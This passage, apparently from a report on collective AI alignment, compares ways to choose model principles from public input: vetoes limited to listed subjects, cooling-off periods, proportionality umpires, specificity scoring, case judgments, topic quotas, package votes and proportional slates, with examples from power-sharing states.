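| Deadlock | Allow vetoes only on listed subjects | In use in some power-sharing states |
| Deadlock | Cooling-off period | In use in Belgium, barely used so far in Northern Ireland |
| Deadlock | Umpire who applies a proportionality test | Proposed for vetoes, though courts use the test in other disputes |
| Vague wording | Score principles for concreteness | Researchers have tested scores, but only proposed adding them to the selection rule |
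| Vague wording | Ask people to judge cases | Researchers have collected judgments without a group veto |
| Vague wording | Give platitudes less weight | Proposed |
| Lost subjects | Select within each topic | Proposed |
| Lost trades | Vote on packages | Common between political parties, proposed for online consultations |
| Deadlock and lost subjects | Replace the veto with a proportional slate | Tested on four small datasets, with an AI model as the judge |

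### Limiting when a group can block

The simplest way to reduce deadlock is to allow vetoes only on listed subjects, as North Macedonia does. A developer might give opinion groups a veto over principles on religion and abortion, and let a majority decide how long the model's answers should be.

Most topics that drew petitions of concern in Northern Ireland's 2011–16 term were ones that lists of vital interests usually cover, so they would have stayed open to veto under such a list. But a list that left out welfare would have prevented about two fifths of the petitions.

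Lists also go out of date. A list written for a chatbot that only answers questions might not cover a model that spends its users' money. The listed subjects would also probably be the ones the groups disagree on most, so much of the deadlock would remain.

A cooling-off period delays the final decision so that the two sides can look for a compromise. Belgium's alarm bell gives the cabinet 30 days. Northern Ireland's parties agreed on a 14-day version in January 2020, as part of a reform of the petition of concern that became law in 2022. Members who sign a petition must now come from at least two parties and state their grounds. In the 14 days after a petition, the Assembly can examine reports on whether the proposal respects equality and human rights.

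The two-party requirement is weak, since the DUP held 38 seats in 2011 and would have needed only one ally. The rest of the reform has hardly been used, because the Assembly still had not adopted the necessary procedures when a petition succeeded in January 2026. The reform also leaves open what should happen if the two sides still disagree after 14 days.

An online consultation could copy the idea by sending a blocked principle back to the participants with each group's objections, then holding a second vote on a revised text. In the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue, a narrower reading of one "red line" similarly removed an objection. The main drawback is that some participants won't come back, and those who do may be unusually committed.

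### An umpire for vetoes

Levy and O'Flynn propose a permanent umpire that could overturn a veto. They prefer a commission or a small citizens' panel to a court, because a court that ruled on vetoes might lose the public's trust in its other work. A commission can also more easily include members of every community and outside experts.

The umpire would adapt the proportionality test, which courts in many countries use to decide whether a government may limit a right. The test has four steps:

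1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Is there evidence that it would serve that aim?
3. Could a less restrictive measure serve the aim equally well?
4. If not, do the benefits justify the burden?

The Supreme Court of Canada applied the test to a Quebec law on commercial signs in *Ford v Quebec*. It accepted that protecting French was a legitimate aim and that a law on signs could serve it, but ruled that this law restricted freedom of expression more than necessary.

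Levy and O'Flynn would examine both the proposal and the veto, because either could be unfair. For example, a party can keep same-sex couples from marrying by passing a bill or by vetoing one. In a rights case, by contrast, only the government has to justify its actions.

In the invented example, the larger group wants a rule that a model should refuse to write jokes about religion, and the smaller group blocks it. Sparing believers from contempt and letting people joke freely are both legitimate aims. The umpire would ask whether refusals actually protect believers, since users can find such jokes elsewhere, and whether a narrower rule would be enough, such as refusing only jokes that dehumanize believers. If the smaller group vetoed the narrower rule too, the umpire would weigh what each group stood to lose and might overrule the veto. Its published reasons would help later drafters predict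 which vetoes would stand.

The drawback is that a few people make the decision, and one of the groups may not trust them. Bosnia's High Representative can break deadlocks, but critics question the office's accountability. Levy and O'Flynn describe their proposal as an ideal that no procedure can guarantee. They also think only a group's own members can say which interests are vital to it.

That last condition is hard to meet on Polis, where opinion groups have no spokesperson and members vote without giving reasons. A developer would have to ask a sample of each group's members why they voted that way. If the developer also appointed the umpire, it could get around any veto.

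### Rewarding concrete principles

An umpire can't do much about vague wording, because nobody vetoes a principle that every group finds harmless. Konya and colleagues propose measuring how concrete each statement is and combining that score with its support across groups.

A developer could combine the group veto with a minimum score for specificity. Ravi and colleagues scored policies 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for one specified parameter and 3 for several that depend on each other. Using that scale, a developer could drop every principle that scores below 2 and apply the veto to the rest. In the earlier quota example, this would remove the 30 pleasantries and make room for all 50 specific principles. Under a pass mark, it would shorten the document without adding any specific principles.

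Language models can apply such a scale fairly reliably. On 12 statements, Claude's specificity scores agreed closely with those of human coders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the sample was small, and the coders had refined their instructions on the same statements.

Prediction markets provide stronger evidence that clarity scores can predict real disputes. People in these markets bet on future events, and a vague contract can leave them arguing about who won. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal in which a language model scored contracts against a clarity checklist. Given a contract that people later disputed and one they did not, the scores would identify the disputed one about three times in four. Hall and Paschal designed their checklist for these contracts, so a developer would need another one for AI principles.

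The DELTA score needs no checklist, and it can also show which kind of ambiguity a text has. If x is a rater's judgment of a case, the score splits exactly into two parts:

disagreement on a case = average of 4 × x × (1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

In the earlier example, "be careful about medicines", the first part captures the raters' indecision about the hospital poem, and the second captures their conflicting verdicts on the higher dose. Chen and Zhang found that more context helps people who can't decide, while discussion helps people who disagree. A drafter could therefore resolve the indecision about the poem by stating what the principle covers, but the groups would have to discuss the dose.

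A minimum score is easy to game. Someone could change the principle to "be careful about medicines in at least 95 percent of answers", which adds a number but no guidance. A strict minimum might also exclude useful broad principles, such as not acting beyond what the user has authorized.

It's unclear how much support a developer would lose by insisting on concrete text. The experiment by Ravi and colleagues could not show whether specificity loses votes, because both groups of students wrote policies that were about equally specific.

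### Judging cases instead of principles

People who can't agree on a principle may still agree on how a model should answer a particular question. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes this argument for a "case law" project at the University of Washington. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes the project's method in four steps. The researchers first collect questions people might ask an AI system in one field, such as law. Experts then identify the details that would change the right answer, such as where the user lives or how serious the problem is. A language model varies these details to create new cases, which members of the public judge. The possible answers ranged from a warning that the request violated the rules to a specific reply with facts.

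A developer could apply the group veto to each answer separately. Suppose two groups consider ten questions about medicines and agree on the best answer to eight. The specification would contain eight precedents, and the default would apply to the other two questions. A vote on "be careful about medicines" would have hidden the two disagreements, while a vote on one detailed rule covering all ten questions might have approved nothing.

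*Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes using such precedents by retrieving similar past cases, selecting those that apply, and basing the new decision on them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) would also use precedents in training, as examples of what a broad principle such as fairness requires. It suggests an "AI Court" to develop this case law. The court would resemble Levy and O'Flynn's umpire, but it would mainly interpret principles that had already passed.

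*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) reports that most of the teams OpenAI funded to gather public input asked participants for abstract principles. It says it is possible to train a model entirely on cases, but difficult to generate enough sensible cases and to settle those that divide people. A group veto doesn't settle the divisive cases, because it leaves them to the default.

Cases are also ambiguous about how far they apply. If every group approves an answer about a painkiller for an adult, someone still has to decide whether it applies to a teenager. In OpenAI's collective alignment exercise, about 1,000 people ranked specific answers, but the exercise did not test whether a model would extend those rankings to new questions in a way each group would accept.

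### Giving platitudes less weight

Blair and colleagues suggest another use for ratings of substance. Their measures score a principle across many splits of the public, one for each statement in the conversation. Moderators or a language model could rate how substantial each statement is, so that splits over platitudes count for less.

Suppose a principle's lowest approval rate is 40 percent among groups split over abortion and 80 percent among groups split over politeness. If both splits get equal weight, its score is 0.60. If the politeness split gets only a tenth of the weight, the score falls to 0.44. This weighting makes it harder for a principle to score well by uniting people who disagree only about trivial things.

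This would not necessarily keep platitudes out of the specification. "Be kind" may win approval on both sides of every split, so it would score highly whatever the weights. A developer who wanted fewer platitudes would also have to mark down the principle directly. The ratings also require judgment, since one rater could read "respect life" as a platitude and another could read it as a position on abortion.

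### Reserving places for each topic

A precise principle on abortion may still rank below one on politeness in cross-group approval. Milli and colleagues suggest taking topic into account in such rankings. Community Notes on contested subjects have low publication rates, which shows why this could matter. Andreou and Sirivianos find this pattern consistent with the topic being the main cause.

A developer with 50 places to fill could choose ten topics and take the five highest-scoring principles on each. A principle on abortion with a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of 0.55 might then be chosen over one on politeness with a score of 0.80. This works only with a quota, because under a fixed pass mark the developer would have to lower the mark for difficult topics.

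Either way, the veto becomes weaker where the groups disagree most. A score of 0.55 could come from 74 percent approval in each of two groups, or from 100 percent in one and 55 percent in the other. The developer could require at least 60 percent approval in every group and leave a place empty if no principle qualified. But the empty places would tend to be on the contested subjects the remedy was meant to help.

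Whoever defines the topics also gains power. Religion would get five places as a single topic, but 15 if the developer counted religious jokes, religious advice and religious history separately.

### Voting on packages

In the earlier example of a lost trade, separate votes left two caution settings unchanged, although both groups would have accepted lowering them together. If the groups voted on packages of principles instead, they could approve that trade.

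Konya and colleagues suggest that a language model could look for such combinations. It would draft statements that combine ideas lacking broad support on their own, participants would criticize and revise the drafts, and everyone would vote on the result.

To build a good package, the drafter needs to know what each group cares about most, which approval rates don't measure. In the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue, participants also ranked the five messages to residents. A message earned 1 point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third for each third and so on, averaged so that each side counted equally. The demand to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest approval of the five but scored 0.47, compared with 0.20 for a regional coalition against violence and extremism.

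Knowing the reasons behind a demand also helps. At the 1978 Camp David talks, Egypt wanted full sovereignty over the Sinai Peninsula, and Israel insisted on keeping some control. Egypt cared most about its historical ownership of the land, while Israel cared most about its own security. Egypt therefore got the whole peninsula, with large parts demilitarized.

The number of possible packages is a serious obstacle. Ten principles that can each be in or out make 1,024 possible packages, and 75 principles make more than 10²². Participants can compare only a few, which gives much of the power to whoever chooses those few. A developer could attach a principle it wants to several that every group likes. Later revisions would also be harder, because removing one principle could undo the bargain that got the others approved.

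### Replacing the veto with a proportional slate

A developer could also replace the veto with a proportional slate, in which each sizable group gets some statements it strongly supports, roughly in proportion to its size, even if other groups reject them. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) presents a way to write such a slate from people's own comments.

The organizer sets the slate's total length, and every participant controls an equal share of the words. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. GPT-4o predicts how much each person would like a statement and writes candidate statements for clusters of people with similar views.

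The method first looks for a statement that enough people would like at the highest level. It assigns that statement to the minimum number of supporters required for its length, then repeats the process with everyone else. It accepts weaker support only when it can't find a strongly supported statement. At the end, each person has one statement that represents them.

If GPT-4o's predictions and drafts were perfect, then whenever a group was large enough to be entitled to a statement that all its members liked at a certain level, at least one member would be assigned a statement they liked at least that much. Mistakes weaken this guarantee gradually. If the drafts attract only half as many supporters as the best possible statements would, a group may have to be twice as large to be sure of representation.

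Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, people's estimated satisfaction with their statement averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 across the datasets. Four simpler methods, such as asking GPT-4o for a proportional slate in a single prompt, averaged between 2.54 and 3.28. The new method did best on every dataset, although its lead over two of the four on the obesity drug reviews could have been due to chance. It also did better for the least satisfied quarter of participants, whose scores reached about 3, compared with 2.0 to 2.8 under the other methods.

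No participant rated these slates. GPT-4o also estimated the satisfaction scores, using a more elaborate prompt than the one used to build the slates. The two sets of predictions had a fairly low correlation. This makes it less likely that the evaluation merely repeated the predictions used to build the slates, but it also means at least one set predicted people's preferences poorly. An earlier version by Fish and colleagues involved hundreds of participants and produced five statements on how chatbots should adapt to individual users.

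### The same votes under both rules

Suppose 90 people vote on six principles of equal length, and the specification has room for three. The voters form two groups, one of 60 and one of 30, and for simplicity everyone in a group votes the same way.

| Principle | Larger group (60) | Smaller group (30) | Veto rule | Proportional slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite | Mild support | Mild support | Chosen | |
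| Admit mistakes | Mild support | Mild support | Chosen | |
| Explain difficult words | Mild support | Mild support | Chosen | |
| Refuse to write jokes about religion | Strong support | Rejects | | Chosen |
| Recommend a doctor in every answer about health | Strong support | Rejects | | Chosen |
| Write a joke about any religion if the user asks | Rejects | Strong support | | Chosen |

The veto rule accepts only the three principles that both groups support, all of them uncontroversial. For the slate, every 30 people can choose one principle. The larger group gets the two it strongly supports and the smaller group gets one, so nobody has to settle for principles they only mildly support.

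Choosing the slate requires knowing how strongly people feel. If the ballot didn't distinguish mild from strong support, as on Polis, the three mild principles would have the most supporters, and the slate could contain the same text the veto rule produces.

The smaller group also loses its protection under the slate. It can't block a rule it strongly dislikes, such as one that makes the model recommend a doctor in every answer about health. A group of fewer than 30 people would not be guaranteed even one principle.

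### When one model has to follow the whole slate

Boehmer and colleagues accept that the statements on a slate may conflict. Conflicting statements are useful in a summary for a city council, which can read both sides and then decide. But a single model can't follow two statements if one requires it to write a joke about religion and the other requires it to refuse.

If the developer leaves the conflict in the text, something else will settle it, such as a tie-breaking rule or an AI judge. OpenAI's Model Spec favors inaction when two top-level rules conflict. Under that rule, the model would refuse the joke, and the smaller group's principle would be in the specification but wouldn't affect the model. An AI judge that counted the principles on each side would tend to favor the larger group, which has more principles.

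The developer could instead reject any statement that contradicts one already on the slate. But the method adds the statement with the most supporters first, so the ban on jokes, with 60 supporters, would be added before the smaller group's principle and block it. This would give the larger group a veto of its own.

Some conflicts disappear if the model can treat users differently. It could refuse jokes about religion by default and write them for users who change a setting. Individual settings are harder to use when the answer affects people other than the user. If one group wants the model to help write political messages tailored to individual voters and another wants it to refuse, letting each user choose gives the first group everything it wants and the second almost nothing.

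A developer could also use the slate to decide what the groups discuss, and keep the veto for the final vote. Each group's strongest demands would go to a drafting stage, where people could narrow them or combine them into packages. The smaller group might accept a ban on jokes that dehumanize believers in return for dropping the rule about doctors. Contested subjects would then reach the ballot in a form that someone had tried to make acceptable, though the default would still apply wherever no draft succeeded.
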